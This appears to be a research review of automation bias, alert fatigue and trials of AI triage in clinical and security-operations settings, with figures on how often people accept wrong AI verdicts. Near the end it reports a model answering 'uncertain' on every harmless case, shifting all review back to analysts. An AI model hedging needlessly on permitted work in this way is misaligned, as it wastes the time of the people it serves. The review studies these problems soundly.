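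Physicians who received correct advice on all six patients scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received wrong advice on three of the six scored 73.3%. The assessors did not know which group a physician belonged to. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the groups did equally well on the three patients for whom both received correct advice, the gap in correct diagnoses on the other three was about 29 percentage points.

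No group worked without AI, so that gap does not measure over-reliance. The comparison physicians had correct advice on every case, so some of the difference may be help that the second group did not get rather than harm from the errors.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, could separate the two. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. In 48 of the decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. These cases test how well physicians check the AI, and they gave up the right answer in 17 of them, or 35%.

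Other trials found less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with and without AI, and adopting a wrong AI answer did harm in 12 of them. That is 0.2% of all the assessments, but 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot with real patients. Notes by physicians who had its help were nearly indistinguishable from notes by physicians who didn't, so wholesale copying is unlikely. But an occasional wrong diagnosis copied from the chatbot would barely show up in such a comparison.

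### Checking figures from an AI

Beck and colleagues ran a much larger experiment that was closer to ordinary review work. They paid 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. Each person saw ten tables and marked each figure as correct or incorrect.

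The researchers randomly varied three conditions. Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, and others only had to mark it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus on top of a £1.95 fee if they were among the most accurate 10%. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those contained an error.

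Having to type in the right value made people object less often. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would therefore not notice that its reviewers were catching fewer of the AI's errors.

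Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference. Three correct answers may be too few to create a habit, since complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in Parasuraman and colleagues' simulator.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules for counting emissions to recognise. Some of these misses may have nothing to do with the AI, because no group worked without suggestions and people who did not understand the rules would probably have made mistakes on their own.

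A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who were more sceptical let fewer wrong figures through and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so it remains unclear whether making someone more sceptical would make them a better reviewer.

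### Is it a bias or a way to save effort?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Someone who accepts an answer without checking it, from an AI that is usually right, may be making a reasonable choice even if it occasionally turns out badly. On this view, people should check more when mistakes have worse consequences for them or when checking becomes easier. If the verdict instead distorts what people notice and remember, these changes should help much less, and errors should persist even when the contrary evidence is easy to see.

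Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when an explanation made the answers easy to check, provided that the maze was hard enough for the explanation to save them work. They also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

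Some of the older evidence fits this account. In Parasuraman and colleagues' simulator, complacency disappeared when people had no other tasks competing for their attention. Skitka also gave 70 students an imaginary emergency in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students were told how reliable each source was, and made 18 choices in which those reliabilities varied. On average, they did not prefer the computer, and they generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than seeing the readings and discounting them.

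The distance to the nearest airport did not affect these choices, but this is little evidence of how people respond to higher stakes, because the more reliable source is the better choice at any distance and the students had no checking left to do.

Other findings are harder to explain as saved effort. The students with the automated aid underrated it, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They knew that the gauges were never wrong, but still followed most of the bad instructions. They showed no sign of saving attention for the joystick, since they steered no better than the students without the aid and reported just as much effort.

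In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in modern cockpits. When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to remember cues they had expected but that had not been present. This suggests that they were not knowingly skipping checks to save time, since someone who did that would have no need to remember a result.

There is little evidence on whether people check more when they have a stake in the answer. Beck and colleagues' bonus had no effect, but it was small and nine in ten participants could not win it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. The four without it all used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs, while several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer. This suggests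 that people check more when they care about the result, but experts also know more, so the comparison cannot separate motivation from skill.

Saving effort explains most of these results, especially those on when people look at all, but it does not explain the pilots' false memories. If an organisation makes checks easier, that should help a reviewer who is saving effort, but a reviewer who misremembers the evidence needs a record of what was there.

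### Why expertise, warnings and explanations often fail

Experts can recognise a wrong answer more easily, but only if they examine the case independently. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

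| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists read the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Their knowledge was the same whether the suggestion was right or wrong. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites evidence from Goddard and colleagues that confidence in one's own decisions reduces reliance on technology, but that growing used to the technology can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts.

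General warnings achieve little. Every student with the automated aid had heard that it could fail. In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some that they must verify each instruction, and added the word "Verify" to the instructions that half of them received. Some students also had a co-pilot, who shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to solve arithmetic problems. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. Adding a second person may not help if both people expect the aid to alert them and so fail to look.

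Students who were taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A student who has learned to distrust instructions can check each one as it arrives, but noticing unannounced events requires scanning the gauges the whole time. The physicians' 20 hours of AI training did not make them immune either, although the trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear how much worse they might have done without it.

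Telling people they will have to answer for their decisions is no more dependable. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Explanations can make an AI's answer easier to check, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

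Sources had both effects on the dermatology physicians. Chanda and colleagues asked them to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the physician had been right and the AI wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they found no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported the AI's answer. The numbers are small, and the AI's more plausible mistakes may also have had more convincing sources. Still, the sources were a useful check when they clearly failed to support the AI's answer.

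In the maze experiments, people could trace a highlighted route and see whether it ran through a wall. Few explanations of a diagnosis or a security verdict are that easy to test, and a reader who cannot test an explanation can judge it only by how plausible it seems.

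## What do false alarms, rare threats and long queues do to attention?

Many review queues contain very few real problems. In the SOC where only about 0.01% of alerts were linked to a true attack, analysts spent almost the whole shift on alerts that turned out not to matter. People who work in such queues respond to fewer warnings and give up searching sooner, even when they have no AI verdict to consult.

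### Why good detectors raise mostly false alarms

Suppose one event in 1,000 is a real attack. A detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. Out of 100,000 events, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. That makes 1,098 alarms, of which 9% are real, or about ten false alarms for each real one. In general,

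share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the base rate, r is the detector's catch rate and f is its false alarm rate. When attacks are rare, f matters much more than r. A detector that caught all 100 attacks would still be right in only 9% of its alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about half.

Axelsson made this argument about security software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The example was a small site whose computers write a million log records and face two attempted intrusions a day. If the software raises 100 false alarms a day, then even if it also detects both intrusions, only two of its 102 alarms are real, or about 2%. Axelsson expected that if only a small share of alarms were real, the person on duty would soon learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate.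 Nobody had yet tested this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on research from settings such as power stations and paper mills.

### What "99% false positives" meant

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs for *99% False Positives*, whose title comes from a lead analyst's estimate of how many of the team's alarms were false. They found that "false positive" covered both false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, and benign triggers, where a rule correctly detects what it was written to detect but there is a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule may flag every computer with an outdated version of Java, although the company knows about these computers and has decided to keep them.

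Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. The figure was also one person's impression, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the detectors were. Some rules were poor, though. One customer sold furniture described as a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database. Every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database, and the security team could not switch the rule off because it also caught real attacks.

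Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted such cases at a US supercomputing centre, the source of the 0.01% figure. They sorted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 48.9% |
| Attacks that failed | 27.4% |
| Unknown | 23.7% |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |

Only 1,114 alerts came from successful attacks, and a single break-in produced 1,101 of those. Another attack, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, set off just one of the almost 25,000 alerts that day.

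A better detector would not remove the benign triggers, because the rules behind them already work as intended. Removing them takes knowledge of the organisation that may not be written down. The most persistent "attacker" in the centre's records, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

The two meanings may also explain why practitioners seem to disagree about how serious a problem false positives are. Lemon (2025) reports in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* that they are the leading operational burden. But SOC staff did not consider them a significant issue in interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, which Alahmadi and colleagues discuss.

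### How many alerts go unread

There is no reliable figure for the share of alerts that security teams leave unread. The latest annual survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had 444 respondents, but *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) gives neither a typical number of alerts nor the share left uninvestigated. Teams most often report the number of incidents they handle, a measure named by 70% of respondents. Crowley points out that a rising count could mean that the team is improving or that attacks are becoming more common.

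Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, the published report of the SANS Institute's 2025 survey, does not contain two widely repeated figures: that two-thirds of teams cannot keep up with their alerts, and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by a security vendor, attributes both to that survey.

Ndichu and colleagues define the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and the decline in decision quality as an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy later on. A team that recorded both could distinguish alerts nobody had time to read from alerts that tired analysts misjudged. The survey gives no overall estimate of either measure from its 87 core studies. Only a few of those studies tested a tool with analysts in a working SOC.

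Surveys paid for by vendors differ widely on how many security alerts go uninvestigated. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes one for Crogl, which sells AI for security operations. The average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to deal with them and investigated 37%, leaving 63% uninvestigated. In a survey for Prophet Security, respondents left an average of 28% uninvestigated, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). The companies behind such surveys benefit if the backlog looks large, and respondents may disagree about whether an alert that software closed automatically counts as investigated.

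A firmer figure comes from the supercomputing centre, where automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts and left about 13,764 a day for a team of nine. If all nine worked eight hours every day and did nothing else, each alert would get about 19 seconds of one analyst's time. Analysts can close many similar alerts together, so they don't need to read every one. But this count includes only alerts from network monitoring, and the team received others as well.

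### How people respond to unreliable alarms

When most alarms are false, people respond to fewer of them. In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of the US retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A new detection tool detected the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to Target's security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the tool's alarms.

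One explanation is probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as acting on it has proved useful in the past. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a before-and-after study from a children's hospital that fits this account. Pharmacists there overrode 93% of drug alerts. After the hospital retired irrelevant alerts, they overrode 86%, so the share they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%. Some of this improvement is automatic, because removing alerts that everyone overrides lowers the override rate even if the remaining alerts get no more attention.

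The number of messages can matter, as well as their accuracy. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text. For each additional message per week, the odds that they remembered a message's content fell by 41%.

### Long watches and rare targets

Vigilance decline is a fall in detection over the course of a watch. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour. Each double jump lasted only a moment, so a brief lapse was enough to miss one.

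A mammogram or an alert in a queue stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening differs from the classic vigilance experiments in this way. People still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

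The usual explanation is that searchers learn when to give up. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, people who expect no target inspect less of the picture before saying there is none, so they are faster but miss more targets.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed only 12%. But the later session was a test rather than ordinary clinical work, which may account for part of the improvement.

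Sawyer and Hancock tested the low-prevalence effect with email attacks in *Hacking the Human* (2018). Participants did simulated office work that involved handling 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate than when they were more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that US airport security officers are also susceptible to the effect.

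*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in order to stop people missing rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This also produced more false alarms, so it seems to have made people readier to report a target whether or not there was one.

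The effects need different remedies. Shorter shifts might help someone who watches a live screen, but they would not make threats more common in a queue. A rested analyst may still stop reading an alert too soon because the last 500 were harmless.

### Repeated reminders in medicine

Hospitals have studied alert fatigue longer than most security teams. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from patient monitors. The effects were mostly negative in 30 of them, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched alarms off.

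Ancker and colleagues tried to find out what causes the decline. They examined records from 2010 to mid-2013 for 112 clinicians at a network of primary care centres in and around New York. The software showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

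If clinicians were overloaded, those with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. If they were instead growing used to each alert, they should accept a new alert often at first and less often over time.

Ancker and colleagues found, after adjusting for other factors, that each additional reminder per visit lowered the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder by 30%. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats lowered it by 10%. A reminder was a repeat if the clinician had already seen the same one about the same patient that year, and about a quarter of the typical clinician's reminders were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to acceptance.

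Ancker and colleagues could follow acceptance rates for six new reminders, and only one rate peaked early and then declined. That reminder was for flu vaccinations, which many patients had probably had elsewhere by then. Other alerts may behave differently. In an earlier study by Embi and Leonard, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

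These results point to repetition rather than workload, but they don't rule workload out. A yearly total of patients is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was on a particular afternoon, and the records contained nothing about time pressure or interruptions. Rejecting a repeated reminder also isn't always a lapse, because a clinician who had a good reason to reject it the first time may still have that reason. Clinicians rejected later repeats 88% of the time when they had rejected the reminder at first, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it.

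Asking staff how tired they are of alerts may not show whether they still pay attention to them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some participants reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

Many of a SOC's benign triggers are repeats too, such as the daily alarm about the same old computer. If analysts respond as the clinicians did, removing these repeats should lead them to pay more attention to the remaining alerts.

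### What an AI filter changes

An AI filter splits a queue into items that people will see and items that it clears. Ndichu and colleagues report that production filters typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of real threats. Suppose a filter with a 2% miss rate processes the 1,098 alarms from the first example and removes 95% of the false ones.

| | All alarms | Left for analysts | Cleared by the AI |
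|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,098 | 147 | 951 |
| Real attacks | 99 | 97 | 2 |
| Share that are real | 9% | 66% | 0.2% |

The analysts now work in a queue where two in three alarms are real. Probability matching and the low-prevalence effect suggest that they will take these alarms more seriously and search them more thoroughly. They may also wrongly report more harmless items, as people did during the bursts when targets were common. AI does the same sorting when it triages emails that employees report as phishing.

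By contrast, someone who rechecks the cleared items is looking through a set where there is about one attack in every 480. Suppose this person misses 30% of attacks, as the radiologists did when cancer was rare, while the analysts with the filtered queue miss 12%. At 2.4 minutes per item, the analysts need about six hours and find 85 attacks, or one every four minutes. The person rechecking needs 38 hours and finds 1.4, or one every 27 hours.

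The true figures for rechecking could be worse, because Evans and colleagues used the same cancers in both settings, whereas the attacks that an AI clears are likely to be the ones that look most harmless. People also become less able to notice the remaining attacks as automation stops more of them, which Sawyer and Hancock call the prevalence paradox. If the filter missed only 0.5% of attacks, about one in 1,900 cleared items would be an attack. People who approve an AI agent's requests for permission may face the same difficulty if nearly every request is harmless.

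Lijo's model predicts a sensible cut in checking as an AI improves. The low-prevalence effect adds to this, because it can make people search poorly even when an organisation has decided that the search is worth paying for.

Filtering may not make threats common enough to help, either. When threats are very rare, removing a fraction s of the harmless items multiplies the proportion of real threats by about 1/(1 − s). At the supercomputing centre, automatic blocking removed 45% of the alerts, but the proportion that came from successful attacks rose only from about one in 13,000 to one in 7,100. Ndichu and colleagues describe a system, DeepCASE, that cut analysts' workload by about 90% in its evaluation. The same reduction in the centre's original queue would leave about one alert in 1,300 that came from a successful attack. Among women who attend breast screening, cancer is several times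 more common than that, at three or four cases per 1,000.

Combining alerts can also remove evidence that a reviewer needs. The centre's monitoring software summarised many scans by the same attacker in a single alert and left out the list of computers scanned. As a result, Yang and colleagues could at first identify the target in only about half of the alerts. They recovered others from connection logs, which the centre keeps for only two years.

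Of the 11 successful attacks at the centre between 2018 and 2022, four set off no relevant network alert. The team learned of them from users or other sources, and could not have found them by checking the alerts more carefully.

Rechecking is more productive when reviewers choose items that are more likely to contain a threat. Ndichu and colleagues describe filters that suppress alerts only when they are highly confident and escalate those they are least sure about. If both of the missed attacks in the example were among the 100 cleared alarms with the lowest confidence, someone who read only those would find one attack in 50 items instead of one in 480. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In Crowley's 2026 report, the SANS instructor Nick Mitropoulos warns that a model trained on known threats may be most confident where an attacker has deceived it.

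## In security operations, does AI help analysts find more attacks?

AI assistance makes security analysts faster, and in one randomised trial it greatly increased the number of attacks they found per minute. It is less clear whether analysts with AI find more attacks in total. Most studies of working teams have measured time but not mistakes. The trial counted mistakes, and its analysts missed far more attacks when the AI had labelled them harmless.

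### Faster work in live operations

Some of the first evidence from working teams came from Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant called Security Copilot. The assistant summarises incidents (groups of related alerts), explains suspicious scripts and suggests responses. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), Microsoft researchers Bono, Grana and Xu compared 89 organisations that adopted it with 88 similar ones that did not. They measured the time between an analyst opening an incident and someone marking it resolved, then compared how that time changed in each group. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a month of easy incidents, would cancel out.

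In the third month after adoption, incidents took about 30% less time than expected from the comparison group's trend. Adopters had averaged 58 minutes per incident beforehand, so this is a reduction of roughly 17 minutes. Incident times did not change significantly in the first or second month, and Bono and colleagues suggest that organisations need time to learn the tool. The third-month result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). When the researchers also counted the very shortest incidents, the reduction fell to 23% and was no longer significant.

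The organisations also chose whether to adopt Copilot. One with a newly increased security budget might have bought the software and hired more analysts in the same month. Those willing to pay for Copilot may also have had the most to gain from it.

The study did not measure whether the resolutions were correct, but a follow-up came closer. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) counted how often teams reopened incidents they had closed, treating a reopening as a sign that the incident was probably closed wrongly the first time. By the third month, incidents at organisations with Copilot were 68% less likely to be reopened. But this result excluded organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents. With those included, the reduction was 19% and not statistically significant. All five versions of the analysis pointed to fewer reopenings, but only the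 main one was statistically significant.

Reopenings are a rough measure of quality. A team reopens an incident when new information arrives, so an attack that nobody discovers counts as a correct decision. A team that stopped reviewing closed cases would also reopen fewer of them.

Adopters' incidents also contained 23% fewer alerts, which the researchers take as a sign that analysts were stopping attacks earlier. Closing incidents too early might produce the same drop. For alerts about possible data leaks, analysts classified the genuine ones about 18% faster after adoption, but their speed on false alarms did not change significantly.

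### A trial with planted AI errors

To count missed attacks, researchers need to know which items are attacks. For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) used emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Experts examined 93 of them closely and found 11 malicious. Bono then tested Microsoft's phishing agent, which was not yet generally available, with 167 professional analysts from outside the company.

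Each analyst sorted 25 emails, five of which were attacks. One group of 52 worked without AI and saw the emails in random order. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and the emails it had flagged as malicious came first. The remaining 59 saw their emails in that same order but were not told that an AI had arranged them. Analysts who made an honest attempt were paid $35 to $85, depending on speed and accuracy. Spotting an attack earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless email.

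The agent had judged all 93 original emails correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see how analysts would handle them. To create a missed attack, Bono took a malicious email that the agent had caught, changed the verdict to harmless and attached a generic explanation that fitted the email. In each queue, the agent appeared to have missed one of the five attacks and flagged one harmless email, so four of its five flags were right. Analysts who saw its verdicts were told in advance that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

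Bono estimates that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This assumes that they read only the flagged emails, because Microsoft's product closes the others without showing them to anyone. In the trial, analysts read all 25 emails, so Bono combined their answers on the flagged ones with the agent's verdicts on the rest. The estimate therefore compares people reading a short list with people reading the whole queue. About 83% of the gain came from the shorter list, and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

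The size of the gain depends on how common attacks are and how accurate the agent is:

| Share of emails that are attacks | Agent's accuracy | Attacks found per minute, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

(Accuracy here means both the share of attacks that the agent flags and the share of its flags that are right.)

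The 80% rows are probably more realistic. Bono chose that figure because it was close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. The agent's perfect score on 11 attacks is weak evidence that its true rate is higher, since an agent that catches 80% of attacks would catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

Finding attacks faster doesn't necessarily mean finding more of them. Analysts without AI caught 79% of the attacks. Analysts who read only the mail flagged by an AI agent would catch 88% if the agent were perfect. With an 80% accurate agent, they would catch 70%, because the agent flags 80% of the attacks and the analysts recognise 88% of those.

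After adjusting for differences in the analysts' experience, Bono estimates that the catch rate dropped by 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and concludes that the added speed does not reduce protection. The trial was too small to establish that. The reported p-value of 0.497 implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 8. That interval is also too wide to answer one of Bono's own research questions, whether the catch rate would stay within about 3 points of the manual rate.

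### What analysts did with the AI's verdicts

Since the analysts read every email, the trial also shows how they responded to each kind of verdict. The table gives the share of emails they judged correctly.

| Email | Analysts who saw the AI's verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that the AI flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Attack that the AI cleared | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless email that the AI cleared | 86% | 65% |
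| Harmless email that the AI flagged | 46% | 52% |

Only the differences in the second and third rows are statistically significant. When the AI had wrongly cleared an attack, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Those who saw the verdict knew that about one in 20 such verdicts was wrong, and they were paid to find attacks.

The analysts treated "malicious" verdicts differently. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the group without AI, though their total time was about the same, and they were not significantly more likely to accept a false flag. Bono's conclusion that they did not rubber-stamp these verdicts seems fair. They took a flag as a reason to look closely and a clearance as a reason to move on. In automation-bias terms, they were more prone to omission errors (missing attacks the agent had cleared)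 than to commission errors (accepting its false flags).

### Should anyone recheck what the AI clears?

Bono recommends that once the AI clears an email, teams close it without reading it. Reading these emails takes a lot of time, and it catches few extra attacks because analysts usually agree with the AI about them.

The same results also support the opposite conclusion, that analysts should keep checking the emails that the AI clears. Analysts who had not seen a verdict caught 83% of the attacks that the AI cleared, so seeing the verdict seems to have made people worse at this check. A team could keep the check but hide the verdict. If nobody reads the cleared emails, the catch rate on the attacks that the AI misses falls from 54% to zero, and the team loses an obvious way to find out how many attacks its AI misses.

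A worked example makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of which are attacks. An 80% accurate AI flags 120 emails, of which 96 are attacks, and clears 880, of which 24 are attacks. If analysts perform as they did in the trial, four ways of organising the work give these results:

| Arrangement | Emails people read | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
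| No AI | 1,000 | 99 | 311 |
| People see the AI's verdict on every email | 1,000 | 97 | 133 |
| People read only flagged emails | 120 | 84 | 13 |
| People see verdicts on flagged emails and recheck the rest without them | 1,000 | 104 | 313 |

Showing people a verdict on every email hardly changes the number of attacks they catch, because they catch more among the flagged emails but miss more among the cleared ones. It does cut false alarms by more than half. If people read only the flagged emails, they do nearly nine-tenths less reading but catch about 15 fewer attacks than they would without AI. Rechecking without verdicts catches the most attacks, but it takes as much reading as working without AI and produces about 300 more false alarms than reading only the flagged emails.

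Whether an organisation should close cleared emails therefore depends on what its analysts do with the time they save. The organisation is safer if they use that time to find more than 15 attacks in alerts that nobody used to read, but it catches fewer attacks than before if it cuts the team instead. Bono points out, though, that attacks may have been too rare in reported mail for some organisations to justify having analysts read it. For them, closing cleared mail removes little checking that would have happened anyway.

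The last row of the table is untested and may be optimistic. Bono made the planted misses from emails the agent had recognised as attacks. Emails that really fool an AI may be harder for people too, so analysts might catch fewer than 83% of them. Attacks would also be rarer among the cleared emails, at one in 37 instead of the one in five in the trial's queue, and people miss more when targets are rare. Analysts who know they are reading only cleared emails can also guess the verdict without seeing it.

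### How many attacks AI agents miss on their own

The case for closing alerts without human review is stronger if the AI misses very few attacks. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) describe how engineers at Amazon Web Services tested their own investigation agent on 794 simulated cases. The engineers took 129 patterns from past incidents and re-enacted variations of them in dedicated cloud accounts, so the attacks left real traces in the logs. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks, or 2.9%. Begimher and colleagues estimate from operational data that mid-level analysts working under time pressure miss 10% to 15%.

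If both figures held in the same queue, alerts that nobody had time to read would be a bigger danger than the agent's mistakes. But the analysts' figure is a rough estimate from different cases, and the comparison does not show what a person could add by checking the agent. Even if the agent misses fewer attacks than people do, a person might recognise the ones it misses.

The agent also raised false alarms on 27% of the harmless cases, so people would still have many alerts to check. In cases with a real attack, it found only about 42% of the evidence beyond the alert that experts expected a thorough investigation to uncover. An analyst who relied on its report might know that an attack had happened but not how far the intruder had got.

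An agent's miss rate also depends a lot on the procedure it follows. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested four small or older language models on a vague alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". The test used logs from one web server, some recorded during a password-guessing attack and some during a quiet period.

In one version of the test, the model received the alert and a short summary of network activity, then gave a verdict straight away. In the other, it first chose searches to run on the logs. A second call to the same model summarised the results, and a third gave a verdict or asked for one more round of searching. Each model could answer "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", and the researchers ran each version 100 times per model on each set of logs. These are the averages across the four models:

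| Verdict | Attack, summary only | Attack, with searches | Quiet period, summary only | Quiet period, with searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0% | 92.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Uncertain | 66% | 5.75% | 56% | 43% |
| Benign | 34% | 1.75% | 44% | 56.5% |

For a team that closes alerts marked benign without reviewing them, the bottom row matters more than the jump from 0% to 92.5%. Searches would have reduced the share of attack alerts that such a team closed from about a third to less than 2%. An "uncertain" verdict takes an analyst's time but still gives someone a chance to find the attack.

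An AI's caution can use up the time it was supposed to save. When it could run searches, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini caught the attack in all 100 runs, but it also answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on the quiet period. A team using it would still have to judge every harmless alert itself, though with more evidence.

The 100 runs repeat a single attack, so they measure how consistent each model is rather than how well it would handle different attacks. Eilertsen and colleagues invented the alert and describe the system as a proof of concept. Their results still show that a model can wrongly clear an alert because it never fetched the relevant evidence. The same model, given the same alert, can be dangerous or fairly safe depending on which searches it can run.

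### An AI assistant in a university SOC

In live work, it is harder to tell whether the analyst or the AI is right. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students worked for 14 months as analysts in a large university's SOC. They built an AI assistant that collects evidence from logs, device records and threat databases, then drafts the report an analyst files when closing an alert. In the last four months, other experienced analysts could choose to use it. Banstola and colleagues compared 108 of the assistant's drafts with the reports six analysts eventually filed.

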